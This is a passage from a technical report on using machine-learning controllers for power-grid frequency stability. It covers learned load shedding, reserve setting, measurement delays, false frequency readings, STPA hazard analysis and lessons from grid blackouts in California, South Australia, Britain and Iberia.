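
The convolutional network was the most accurate classifier, but the agent trained on it performed worst. Justin and Paternain attribute this to poor generalisation, probably because the accuracy test used randomly generated operating points, whereas the agent creates new ones by cutting load at seven particular places. Training also pushes the agent towards any state the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. A substitute's high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence of how well a controller trained on it will perform.

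The two agents outperformed the one trained on full simulation partly by disconnecting more customers. The agent trained with the graph network, whose structure follows the layout of the grid's lines, shed about 30% more load, and the agent trained with the ordinary network shed about 50% more.

Missing data made the substitute even more misleading. When a quarter of the buses supplied no measurements, the support vector machine rated 99.0% of the outcomes safe, but full simulation gave 83.6%. The simulated figure is the same as for complete data, which suggests that nobody repeated the simulation with data missing. The true share of safe outcomes could be lower than 83.6%, because the process stops shedding load as soon as the classifier labels the state safe. The share that the graph network rated safe hardly changed, falling from 88.5% with complete data to 88.2%.

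The paper's abstract claims better performance than conventional load shedding, but its results compare the learned agents only with one another, not with a relay scheme. The paper also reports that the agent favoured the right location in "7360 out of 1000 test cases", which is an obvious misprint, so this claim is unsupported. *Application of Machine Learning for Power System Frequency Stability* (Kilembe, 2025) applies a similar approach to larger grid models, including a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid, and adds a physics-based shield around the agent.

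### Estimates that set reserves in advance

Machine learning can also help before a disturbance by estimating how much inertia the grid has, how far frequency would fall, or how large an imbalance to expect. Operators can use these estimates to decide how much reserve to buy.

After a known loss, an engineer can use the RoCoF formula to calculate the stored energy from the measured RoCoF. In the worked example, a RoCoF reading 10% too low would give 111 GW·s instead of 100. Large losses are too rare to keep this figure current, so a learned estimator uses data that are always available, such as generator schedules, demand and small fluctuations in frequency. Its training data must come from simulations or past losses for which the inertia is already known.

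In *Machine Learning-Based Security Assessment and Control for Bulk Electric System Operation*, Yuan, Tan and Zhang (2020) estimated the frequency nadir directly from inertia and generator schedules. On a simulated 18-bus grid, their neural network was 99.7% accurate on schedules from the same day as its training data. It assessed 86 scenarios in about 0.18 milliseconds, while simulation took about an hour.

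A companion model, which estimated how fast protection must clear a short circuit to keep the generators in step, had much larger errors on a second day's schedules. Yuan and colleagues thought the training data were too few and too similar. Adding 10 to 20% of the second day's scenarios to the training set greatly reduced the errors. The 99.4% accuracy they reported for nadir predictions on the second day comes from a model that had already trained on a fifth of that day's data, so it doesn't show how accurate the model would be on an entirely new day.

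The same group used about 2,000 simulations of the western North American grid to train a model that sets reserves. The model uses the inertia, the governor capacity and a target frequency nadir to calculate how much solar output to hold back, so that the panels can increase their output after a loss of generation. On a day outside the training set, it set a reserve 40% smaller than a fixed requirement, and the simulated nadir was within 0.01 Hz of the target.

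Forecasts of imbalance need more data than past frequency. Kruse found that a model using only the frequency record could not represent outside influences, and so added data on generation, demand and prices. Forecast errors were an important influence in Scandinavia. Kilembe built a neural network into the program that chooses the lowest-cost generator outputs, so that the program avoids schedules whose predicted frequency nadir is unsafe.

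An error here is easy to miss. If a model overestimates inertia, the operator buys too little reserve, and frequency still looks normal until a large loss occurs. But the operator has time to check the model's choice. The simulations that Yuan and colleagues replaced with a learned model took about 40 seconds per scenario on their small grid, so an operator could let the model search through thousands of schedules and then simulate the chosen one in full. Larger grids would take longer to simulate, but the reserves aren't needed until the next day.

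### What grid operators were using in 2025 and 2026

The industry mostly reports using AI for forecasting and advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use, and one expert doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, operators also use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches, so an assessor needs to find out whether the software opens them or only identifies the faulty section.

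RAND also describes AI products that do control equipment. One adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and another shifts electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening. Both work in closed loop on real demand, but they manage it over hours rather than correcting frequency disturbances within seconds.

Other projects are still in research or trials. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding faster connection studies and real-time support for operators, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test tools for control-room staff in the laboratory's operations centre.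 They aim to "augment human oversight", according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

Announcements can make software that only gives advice sound as if it controls the grid. In May 2026, the software company Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced that it would "Deploy Operational AI to the Electric Grid" with National Grid, a utility in New York and Massachusetts. The company describes the software as working "autonomously", but this refers to generating and comparing planning scenarios. The software gives people recommendations, at first about where to connect small generators, how to prepare for extreme weather and where outages are. None of these initial uses is frequency control. Readers can test any claim that AI is "running" a grid by asking which switch or set-point the software can change without approval, and how many megawatts that affects.

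The evidence on learned controllers that correct frequency in closed loop comes mainly from simulation. In *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection*, Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues (2024) judged that machine learning in protection and control was in its early stages. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) still calls practical deployment of reinforcement learning challenging because of safety constraints, the amount of training experience it needs, and rare but critical events. These are researchers' judgements, not a survey of operators. A battery owner could install a learned droop curve without announcing it, so the lack of a public example wouldn't prove that nobody has done so.

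### Choosing a layer

Reserve setting is the best place to start using a learned controller. The possible saving is large, the model can cover many more scenarios than simulation can, and engineers can check its answer before the grid depends on it. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, also want people to be able to validate the output of such systems, which is realistic at the time scale of reserve setting.

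Secondary control could benefit greatly from anticipating predictable imbalances, and operators have time to return to the conventional program. The learned controller should be limited in how far it can move total output in each cycle, and neighbouring operators need to know that it is in use. In RAND's simulations, grid performance began to decline as more operators used AI, partly because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves.

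Using a learned controller for droop helps most when inertia is low, which is also when the time budget is shortest. An engineer could keep the ordinary droop line and let the learned controller add only a limited correction. The worked example had 0.2 GW of spare response, enough to cover a learned correction of that size if it failed to respond. If the correction acted in the wrong direction, the shortfall would be twice its size, so 0.1 GW is the safer limit.

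Load shedding leaves the least room for error because there is no automatic layer behind it. Porawagamage and colleagues divide a relay's reliability into dependability, the certainty that it will operate when it should, and security, the certainty that it will not operate when it shouldn't. A learned system that lacks dependability could let the grid collapse, and one that lacks security disconnects customers unnecessarily. They suggest adding the learned part on top of a simpler protection principle and confining it to a region of well-understood physical quantities. For frequency, that would mean keeping the fixed-threshold relays, with settings that the learned system cannot change. The learned system could then start batteries or make small targeted cuts in load before frequency reaches the relays' thresholds.

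## Tracing how a malfunction delays correction

A battery that corrects a frequency disturbance has to measure frequency, work out whether the change is serious, choose an output, send the command and change its power. These steps take time even when everything works, and the worked example allowed 0.5 seconds for them. In *Technology Capabilities for Fast Frequency Response*, written for Australia's market operator, Miller, Lew and Piwko (2017) thought a total of 0.25 to 0.5 seconds would be fast enough. Their hardest case was South Australia, where losing a fully loaded link to the neighbouring state could make frequency fall by more than 4 Hz per second, reaching the load-shedding threshold of 49 Hz in less than 250 milliseconds (ms).

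### From sensor to equipment

Many fast controllers rely on phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record the size and timing of the voltage waveform against an accurate clock. Frigo, Derviškadić and colleagues (2019) note that PMUs use short measurement windows to report within tens of milliseconds, while relays that act on RoCoF use longer ones. A controller may also need a state estimate, a calculated value for something it cannot measure directly, such as the charge left in a battery or the condition of a distant part of the grid.

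Most of the times below are 2017 figures from Miller and colleagues, so newer equipment may be faster. The polling interval comes from NERC, and the inference times come from experiments by Lou and colleagues and by Karacelebi and Cremer.

| Step | Typical time | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and frequency calculation | 24–65 ms for a fast PMU, according to its manufacturer; about 200 ms for a recorder in a real disturbance | Frozen or noisy reading; false frequency after a fault |
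| Filtering | 100–500 ms averaging window | A short window passes false readings; a long one delays true ones |
| State estimate | About 500 ms to compare PMUs at several sites; 2–6 s between central polls | Missing site, old data, wrong battery charge |
| Model inference | 0.03 ms for a small classifier; 8.4 s for a method that first collects data on the disturbance | Wrong output, overloaded processor |
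| Communication | 7 ms over a dedicated link to many substations | Congestion, lost messages, clocks that disagree |
| Actuator | Several hundred ms for equipment not optimised for speed; about 1 s before a governor adds any power | Empty battery, plant already at full output |

Waiting for reliable measurements therefore usually takes much longer than the neural network's own arithmetic. An Arizona utility avoids most of that wait with a scheme that directly detects when two of the three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear station have tripped. Detection takes about one cycle of the grid's 60 Hz supply (17 ms), the decision 1 to 4 ms, and the signal to the substations 7 ms. But such a scheme responds only to the failures its designers planned for.

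The controller's cycle also adds a variable delay. A program that runs every 100 ms may start its next run just after the disturbance or almost 100 ms later. Suppose the measurement takes 200 ms to become reliable, the link takes 7 ms and the inverter takes 200 ms. The worst-case total is then 507 ms, slightly over the half-second allowance, although the average across tests would be about 457 ms. A safety case should use the worst-case delay, and engineers should look for it by starting the disturbance at many points in the cycle.

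### False frequency readings after a fault

Frequency is hardest to measure in the first few cycles after a fault because no instrument measures it directly. Instruments calculate it from how quickly the voltage's phase (its position within a cycle, from 0 to 360 degrees) advances. Calculating the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) from that result amplifies any noise.

A short circuit or a switched line can shift the phase abruptly while every rotor keeps turning at the same speed. As Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Redefinition of Frequency and ROCOF*, explain, conventional methods convert that shift into a false change of frequency. Averaged over the measurement window, its size is

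false deviation = phase step in degrees ÷ (360 × window in seconds)

A 10-degree phase step measured over a 100 ms window gives a frequency error of 0.28 Hz. In the worked example, frequency falls by only 0.025 Hz in the first 100 ms, so the error would be eleven times the true change. Miller and colleagues illustrate a more extreme case, a 20-degree step measured over 10 ms. The calculated frequency drops to about 45 Hz, and the calculated RoCoF is −500 Hz per second in one window and +500 in the next.

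A longer window reduces the error but prolongs it, because the step affects every reading until it leaves the window. A longer window also delays correct readings, which lag by half the window's length plus the time needed for calculation and transmission.

Recordings from a real grid show the same effect. During a storm over south-east England in January 2017, several faults on 400-kilovolt lines shifted the phase by up to 20 degrees. Three PMUs with windows of 40 to 60 ms reported deviations of about −1 Hz and +0.7 Hz, although the underlying frequency had not changed. RoCoF was outside the normal range even after Roscoe and colleagues averaged over half a second.

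A device can pass its standard test and still do this. The PMU standard includes a 10-degree phase step but allows the frequency output to take almost any value until a set response time has passed. Roscoe and colleagues propose calculating an "underlying frequency" that leaves out phase steps. A specification from the IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, covers how to declare a frequency measurement's delay. Anyone approving a controller should ask for the declared delay and for the device's response to phase steps of at least 20 degrees.

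An accurate frequency reading can still leave it unclear whether fast corrective action is needed. Miller and colleagues simulated the separation of South Australia from the rest of the Australian grid in November 2015 and compared it with a line fault that cleared by itself. Only the separation required fast corrective action, but after 0.1 seconds frequency was about 0.07 Hz low in both cases. Distance adds a further delay. PMU recordings published by ENTSO-E show that when Switzerland lost 1,000 MW of generation, frequency in Turkey responded about four seconds later. A controller in Turkey could not have responded to frequency any sooner, so a test of a controller's speed should measure from when the change reaches its own sensor.

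These errors are a particular risk for learned controllers. A simulator based on the swing equation calculates frequency from rotor speed, so it never produces a phase step. A network trained on it would first receive false readings on the real grid. To avoid this, engineers can add phase steps to the simulated voltage and process it with the same measurement software the plant uses.

### How a response comes late

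Correction can come late in five ways:

- Computation or communication is slow.
- The controller does not recognise the disturbance.
- The controller takes a wrong action, which it must reverse before it can help.
- The controller is faulty but appears healthy, so nothing activates the backup.
- People need time to diagnose the problem.

Slow computation or communication delays the whole response and uses up the time budget directly. Miller and colleagues considered communication too slow for most controllers that run a whole wind or solar plant from one place, and suggested putting fast frequency control in each unit. This may be awkward for a large neural network, which is easier to run on one central computer than in hundreds of inverters. Simulations by Lou and colleagues show the harm from delay, though with a conventional controller.

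A controller can also fail to recognise a disturbance even when its data arrive on time. Any detector must balance speed against false alarms, as the two Australian simulations illustrate. Porawagamage and colleagues think machine learning could ease this trade-off by using more inputs to detect faults earlier, but they warn that a learned classifier can get individual cases wrong even when its overall performance is satisfactory. A network that is right in 99% of 10,000 test cases is still wrong in 100, and those might include the large losses that matter most. The ambiguity at 0.1 seconds comes from simulation, and it is an inference that this ambiguity would make a learned frequency controller miss a real disturbance.

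A wrong action does more harm than no action. If a battery that should be supplying 100 MW charges at 100 MW for two seconds, the grid loses 0.4 GW·s of energy, as much as if the battery had done nothing for four seconds. In the worked example, this lowers the nadir by 0.1 Hz, provided the battery returns to its planned output before the nadir.

Phase steps have caused conventional equipment to act wrongly in real incidents. In August 2016, a phase step in California made the calculated frequency cross a trip setting, and solar plants disconnected. In May 2016, a step of 5 to 6 degrees disconnected about 400 MW of solar generation in south-west England. The English relays detected the phase step itself and worked as designed. A learned controller given the readings from January 2017 might discharge sharply and then charge, but this too is an inference.

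### When a faulty controller appears healthy

Most automatic checks detect obvious faults. A watchdog timer activates the backup if a program stops sending messages, and a range check does so if a value is impossible. Neither helps when a neural network keeps running but gives plausible, wrong outputs. The network calculates an output for any set of numbers, and engineers usually limit that output to what the battery can deliver, so a wrong output still passes the range check.

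A frozen frequency sensor can go unnoticed until a power station fails. If the reading sticks at 50.00 Hz, the correct response to that reading is zero power, which is also close to the right output for much of an ordinary day. The same could happen with a conventional controller, but an engineer can check its output by calculating what the droop line should give.

This check is much weaker for a learned controller because its output is supposed to differ from the droop line. For the earlier 100 MW battery, ordinary droop gives 60 MW at a deviation of 0.3 Hz and the learned curve gives 100 MW. A monitor that compares the output with the droop line must tolerate a difference of at least 40 MW, or it would reject the network when it is working correctly. It would then also accept 20 MW, which is 80 MW less than the engineers intended. A second copy of the network doesn't help, because it would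 produce the same wrong output from the same inputs. If frequency is the only input, engineers can store the approved curve and compare the output with that, but with many inputs there are too many combinations to store.

In Justin and Paternain's load-shedding simulations, the convolutional classifier wrongly labelled the grid safe in at least six cases in a hundred, so the process stopped too early with no sign of a fault. A battery's frequency controller could fail in the same way, but this is an inference. The best way to catch such a failure is probably to check the plant's output with an independent sensor. If frequency is 0.3 Hz low and the measured output hasn't risen, something is wrong, even if the network's inputs and outputs look normal.

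If no automatic check detects the fault, a person has to. Human diagnosis is far too slow to affect the first nadir, but its speed matters for secondary control and for the next disturbance. In the earlier example, the agent moved output 20 MW the wrong way every 4 seconds. If diagnosis took five minutes, the error would reach 1,500 MW, provided the agent had that much generation to command.

Poor records slow diagnosis. *Grid-scale Energy Storage Hazard Analysis & Design Objectives for System Safety* (Rosewater, Lamb and colleagues, 2020), which analyzes the hazards of a grid battery, points out that a temperature reading with the wrong timestamp could make an effect appear to come before its cause. It also describes firefighters asking the battery's owner for information when the owner knows no more than they do. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but a frequency controller could cause similar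 confusion. Its log should include every input with its timestamp, the network's output, the power actually delivered and which controller was in charge.

### Applying STPA to a battery plant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before a system goes into service. Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. It has four steps:

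1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, look for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The context matters because discharging a battery at 100 MW is right when frequency is 49.5 Hz but wrong when it is 50.5 Hz.

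The usual alternative to STPA, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often each component fails and combines the results. Rosewater and Williams (2015), in *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage*, argue that it tends to underestimate risk in complex systems, where failure data are sparse and software is hard to assess. STPA found causes of accidents in their battery system that the conventional method had missed. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely each cause is, so a safety case still needs test results and failure rates where they exist.

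Published analyses cover parts of the problem. Karatzas and Chassiakos (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems*, apply STPA to managing electricity demand. Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification*, study solar inverters that control voltage, and identify late set-points as a cause of voltage oscillations. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, examine a neural-network autopilot for a proposed test flight. A separate safety filter can change the autopilot's commands, and a human pilot can take over. A learned battery controller would need a similar arrangement, except that the first seconds of a frequency disturbance pass too quickly for a person to intervene.

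For a hypothetical 100 MW battery plant, the loss to prevent is the disconnection of customers. The hazards are that the plant fails to support frequency, worsens the imbalance or causes oscillations. The learned controller commands the inverters and receives measurements of frequency, battery charge and delivered power as feedback. The table shows the third and fourth steps applied to the discharge command.

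| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Symptom | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: no discharge after a power station fails | Frozen sensor, or the network treats the loss as a fault that will clear | Frequency falls but delivered power stays flat | Ordinary droop in each inverter, with its own frequency measurement | Ambiguity shown in simulation; the network's error is inferred |
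| Wrongly given: full discharge when frequency is normal | Phase step after a distant fault | Sudden swing in power while rotor speeds hardly change | Measurement that rejects phase steps, and a limit on power until a second reading agrees | False readings recorded; conventional equipment has tripped on them; the network's response is inferred |
| Mistimed: discharge starts two seconds late | Congested link or overloaded processor | Old timestamps; power lags behind frequency | Inverters ignore old commands and switch to local droop | Harm from delay shown in simulation with conventional control |
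| Wrong duration: discharge stops before slower reserves take over | Overestimated battery charge, or training that rewarded only the first few seconds | Frequency recovers, then dips again | Reserved energy, checked independently, and a gradual reduction in power | Inferred |

The required duration depends on the service. In 2017, ERCOT was proposing a fast response lasting up to 10 minutes, for which a 100 MW battery would need about 17 MWh in reserve. A 30-second simulation would not show that the battery was going to run out.

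A correct command can also have no effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that STPA includes commands that equipment does not receive or carry out properly. For instance, the network could request 100 MW from a battery that is already discharging at full power to sell energy. The battery could add nothing, even though every component would be working as designed.

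Engineers can turn the resulting scenarios into tests. Smith and colleagues traced late voltage set-points to slow feedback, perhaps over an inadequate or jammed wireless network. They then specified an experiment that varies the delay's length and the number and location of affected controllers. The same approach would suit the battery plant, where tests could also vary inertia and the size of the loss.

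Safeguards need the same analysis because they issue commands too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends repeating STPA after adding a safeguard, and gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. Rosewater and colleagues found a similar problem with fire suppression, where putting out a battery fire could let explosive gas build up because the flames were no longer burning it. If a fault causes a phase step and also trips a power station, a filter that ignores readings for 200 ms after the step would delay the battery plant's response to the trip. The switch to ordinary droop could also happen too late or unnecessarily, or the plant could flip back and forth between controllers.

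STPA is less helpful in explaining why a network gives a wrong output. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that every study it surveyed treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. It proposes a more detailed version, DeepSTPA, whose case studies include an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. At the battery plant, engineers could begin by adding the training process to the control structure, with the simulator, the reward and the choice of training cases as separate parts. The missing phase steps would then show up as a fault in the simulator, which engineers could correct before retraining the network.

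## Learning from recorded grid failures

Investigators attributed the large grid failures described below to conventional causes, such as fixed trip settings, unstable voltage controls and relays that were too sensitive or too slow. They did not attribute any to a learned frequency controller. However, these few well-known events can't rule out that a learned controller has contributed to some other incident, which could easily have gone unrecorded.

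Investigators of grid failures often lack data. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) could not establish exactly which small generators had disconnected or why, partly because most local network companies recorded generation only every half hour. Ofgem also had information that some inverters might contain manufacturers' settings unknown to the network companies and even to the generators' owners. A neural network in a device could go unnoticed in the same way. AI incident databases depend largely on public reports, so they would probably never include a battery that responded a second late when nothing else went wrong.

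Even a complete record with no failures would be weak evidence of safety while few learned controllers are in service. If they had operated through 20 large disturbances without failing, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14% per disturbance, at 95% confidence. Failures of conventional equipment can't be used to estimate that rate, but they do show what measurements a controller receives in a real disturbance, how the equipment around it reacts, and how much time is left for corrective action.

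### California, August 2016: a false reading of 57 Hz

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 line faults in a day. Protection cleared the most serious fault, at 11:45, in 42 ms. The fault did not cut any solar plant off from the grid, yet solar output fell by nearly 1,200 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced about 700 MW of this to inverters that measured the frequency incorrectly.

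The fault shifted and distorted the voltage waveform, so the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 ms of a reading at or below 57 Hz and to wait about five minutes before restarting. Another 450 MW stopped because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on overcurrent, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

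The 10 ms setting came from a misunderstanding. NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, and manufacturers thought this required inverters to disconnect, when it only allowed them to. If engineers made the same mistake and penalised a reinforcement learning agent for staying connected below 57 Hz, it would learn to disconnect just as quickly, and its high reward would make the training look successful.

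After the fire, one manufacturer and the Californian grid operator agreed to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds and high-frequency trips by two seconds. This delay is sensible for a protective trip, but it would not work for a controller that has to correct frequency. In the 100 GW·s worked example, the time budget is 2.2 seconds, so load shedding would start first if the whole response were delayed by five seconds to confirm the reading.

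A corrective controller therefore needs a faster way to reject false readings. It could, for example, check whether the change is physically possible. A real fall from 60 to 57 Hz in 42 ms would mean a RoCoF of about 70 Hz per second, nearly 300 times the initial RoCoF in the worked example. This check would catch only extreme errors, since a smaller phase step can produce a believable reading.

Manufacturers confirmed the cause by playing recordings of the fault back into their inverters, and one inverter model reproduced the false reading. Engineers could test a neural network the same way, but correcting it would be harder. The inverters needed a new value for one setting. Retraining a network on the recorded waveform could also change its response to other disturbances, so engineers would have to repeat the tests it had already passed.

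The western grid absorbed the loss easily, but NERC was concerned about the effect of more plants using the same settings. In its simulations, a single transmission fault could lower the voltage below 90% at inverters with a total output of about 7,200 MW. NERC recommended that inverters that stop briefly for low voltage restore their output within five seconds. It later issued an alert about inverter settings, according to *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a post by ESIG, an association of grid engineers.

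The problem also predated the investigation. Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they counted eleven similar losses by May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, describes four more disturbances between March and June 2024 in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. The largest removed 1,046 MW of solar and wind generation. The causes may have differed from those in 2016, but plants again stopped producing after faults that protection had cleared normally.

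### South Australia, September 2016: too fast for load shedding

South Australia lost its entire electricity supply on 28 September 2016, after tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. The state had been using 1,826 MW, of which 883 MW came from wind farms and 613 MW from neighbouring Victoria. Five line faults caused six voltage dips in less than 90 seconds.

AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by Australia's market operator, found that the wind turbines rode through the individual dips as they should. But many turbines also counted the dips. If the count within two minutes exceeded a preset limit, the turbine reduced its output, stopped or disconnected. The limit was two dips at some wind farms and five at others. AEMO's recordings show the last seconds:

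- **16:18:08.8:** The first wind farms exceed their limit. They lose about 200 MW over the next few seconds.
- **16:18:15.1:** The sixth dip takes more wind farms over their limit, and another 260 MW disappears. This includes one wind farm that had no such limit but recovered slowly after each dip.
- **16:18:15.8:** The main link to Victoria, which has been making up the difference, overloads and trips. South Australia loses about 900 MW of imports.
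- **16:18:16:** Frequency collapses, and the whole state loses power.

The gas-fired generators still running stored about 3,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. The RoCoF formula gives a rough estimate of 50 × 900 ÷ (2 × 3,000) = 7.5 Hz per second. Load shedding began at 49 Hz and should have disconnected the last customers in the scheme at 47.5 Hz. At the estimated rate, frequency falls through that range in 0.2 seconds. The load-shedding equipment needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to measure the frequency and open its circuit breakers. Below 47 Hz, the remaining generators no longer had to stay connected, and they tripped.

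The estimate is uncertain because the voltage's phase jumped when the link opened, and AEMO could not tell whether its frequency recordings were accurate. AEMO also doubted that load shedding would have prevented the blackout even if it had worked. With 60% of demand disconnected, the remaining load of about 800 MW might still have been more than the surviving generators could supply.

A fast battery controller could not have saved the grid at that point either. The response in the worked example starts after 0.5 seconds, but at 7.5 Hz per second, frequency falls from 50 to 47 Hz in 0.4 seconds. A controller would have had to act in the seven seconds before the link tripped, when it could have relieved the link by discharging batteries or disconnecting customers.

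The controller could have used those seven seconds only if it had accounted for the possibility that one more dip would remove another 260 MW. Nobody operating the grid knew this could happen. AEMO approves new wind farms partly by simulation, and the models that the owners had supplied left out the limit on repeated dips. A controller trained on those models would have treated the turbines as able to ride through any number of dips.

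Ordinary approval tests were also unlikely to reveal the limit. Causing faults on a live network is risky, so AEMO relied on simulations of severe faults and recordings of real ones. It had received no reports of trouble with repeated faults. A learned controller whose output depends on recent events could have the same weakness, because it might respond differently to the third dip than to the first. Engineers should test it with sequences of faults as well as a single severe one.

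The comparison with learned controllers is imperfect here too, because a neural network might change its behaviour after several dips without anyone having designed or recorded a threshold. The turbine manufacturers could look up the limits and raise them because they had set them deliberately, to protect the machinery from repeated stress.

The new limits were tested in March 2017, when three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. All the running wind farms whose original limit had been two dips stayed connected. AEMO thinks some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected under the old settings. AEMO also restricted imports so that losing the main link would not cause a RoCoF above 3 Hz per second, and required a minimum number of conventional generators to be running. With 3,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the RoCoF limit allows about 360 MW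 over the link. At 3 Hz per second, frequency would take half a second to fall from 49 to 47.5 Hz, twice the longest load-shedding delay.

AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, later introduced rules on inertia, system strength and emergency frequency control. AEMO's *Separation leading to under-frequency in South Australia* (2023) warns that the growth of small-scale solar is making the load-shedding scheme less effective. The relays disconnect the panels along with the customers, a problem Bell also raises about Britain.

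### Britain, August 2019: one fault, many reactions

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019. Protection cleared the fault within 80 ms. Load shedding came within 80 seconds of the strike, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?* Most of the following timeline comes from Ofgem's report.

| Time after the strike | Event | Total generation lost |
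|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm loses 737 MW, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips (244 MW), and small generators that detect the phase step disconnect (150 MW) | About 1,130 MW |
| Almost immediately afterwards | Small generators with sensitive RoCoF relays disconnect (350–430 MW) | About 1,500 MW |
| 25 seconds | Frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz and starts to recover | |
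| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford shuts down (210 MW), and more small generators trip at 49 Hz (about 200 MW) | At least 1,990 MW |
| Within 80 seconds | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnect 892 MW of demand | |
| About 90 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's second gas turbine (187 MW) | |
| Within 5 minutes | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | |
| Within 45 minutes | All customers have power again | |

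The grid operator had enough automatic response and reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. Ofgem thought load shedding was inevitable once the combined losses exceeded that amount.

The failure at the Hornsea 1 wind farm is the closest parallel to a malfunctioning learned controller, although the fault was in conventional voltage control. The onshore control system worked as expected, but the offshore turbine controllers reacted incorrectly to voltage fluctuations. The onshore and offshore controls began to work against each other, and two of the wind farm's three sections shut down.

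Two warnings preceded the shutdown. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without loss of output. Before that, simulations had shown problems with the voltage control at the planned full output of 1,200 MW, and the manufacturer had proposed a software update for 13 August. The simulations had not predicted the problem at 799 MW or that the wind farm would shut down. The owner had not told the grid operator about the problem, and the operator had relied heavily on the owner's own certification that the wind farm complied with the rules.

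A learned controller could similarly be stable on its own but unstable when connected to neighbouring controllers. Engineers should simulate it with the plant's other controllers at many output levels, and investigate brief oscillations even if nothing trips. Hornsea 1 received its software update the day after the power cut. A quick update would be riskier for a neural network, because a retrained network is in effect a new controller.

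The response to the disturbance also fell short. Providers of primary response, due within 10 seconds, delivered 17% less than required, and providers of secondary response, due within 30 seconds, delivered 14% less. In Britain, secondary response is an automatic service, separate from the central secondary control described earlier. Ofgem did not think full delivery would have prevented load shedding. The shortfall would have mattered more in the worked example, where a 17% cut would reduce the 1.2 GW response to 0.996 GW, slightly less than the 1 GW loss. A learned controller designed for full delivery of the contracted response would therefore hold back too much of its own, so its training should include providers that deliver late or only partly.

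Load shedding also removed less demand than expected. Local networks disconnected 892 MW, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. About 550 MW of small generation was apparently lost at the same time, and Ofgem wanted the reasons investigated. A load-shedding agent trained in a simulator that counts the full 892 MW as the reduction would overestimate the effect of its action by a factor of about 2.5. Some of the disconnected customers and generators had been providing response or reserve, so losing them also hindered recovery.

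The steam turbine at Little Barford had three independent speed sensors, and its control system shut the turbine down because they disagreed. That protected the turbine but made the shortage worse. On the railways, 29 trains shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 stayed locked until a technician could reset them. A battery controller with conflicting measurements should switch to a simpler response where it safely can, and it needs a tested way to return to service if it shuts down.

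Ofgem recommended a review of how much reserve and inertia the operator should hold, better checks on complex generators, and faster changes to the settings of small ones. It also criticised the operator for letting Hornsea 1 and Little Barford reconnect before anyone had fully established why they had failed. Operators should likewise fully establish why a learned controller took an unexplained action before returning it to service.

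### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a voltage problem

The blackout of 28 April 2025 shut down the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. The first generators tripped at 12:32, and the collapse took about 90 seconds. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, although *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) puts the last restoration at around 17 hours.

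In March 2026, a 49-member expert panel published its final report on the 2025 Iberian blackout. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the disconnection of generators in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026). Reactive power is the part of the power flow that supports voltage without delivering energy to customers. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the inability to control excessively high voltage a "key" factor. UKERC emphasises that neither a lack of inertia nor too much renewable energy caused the collapse.

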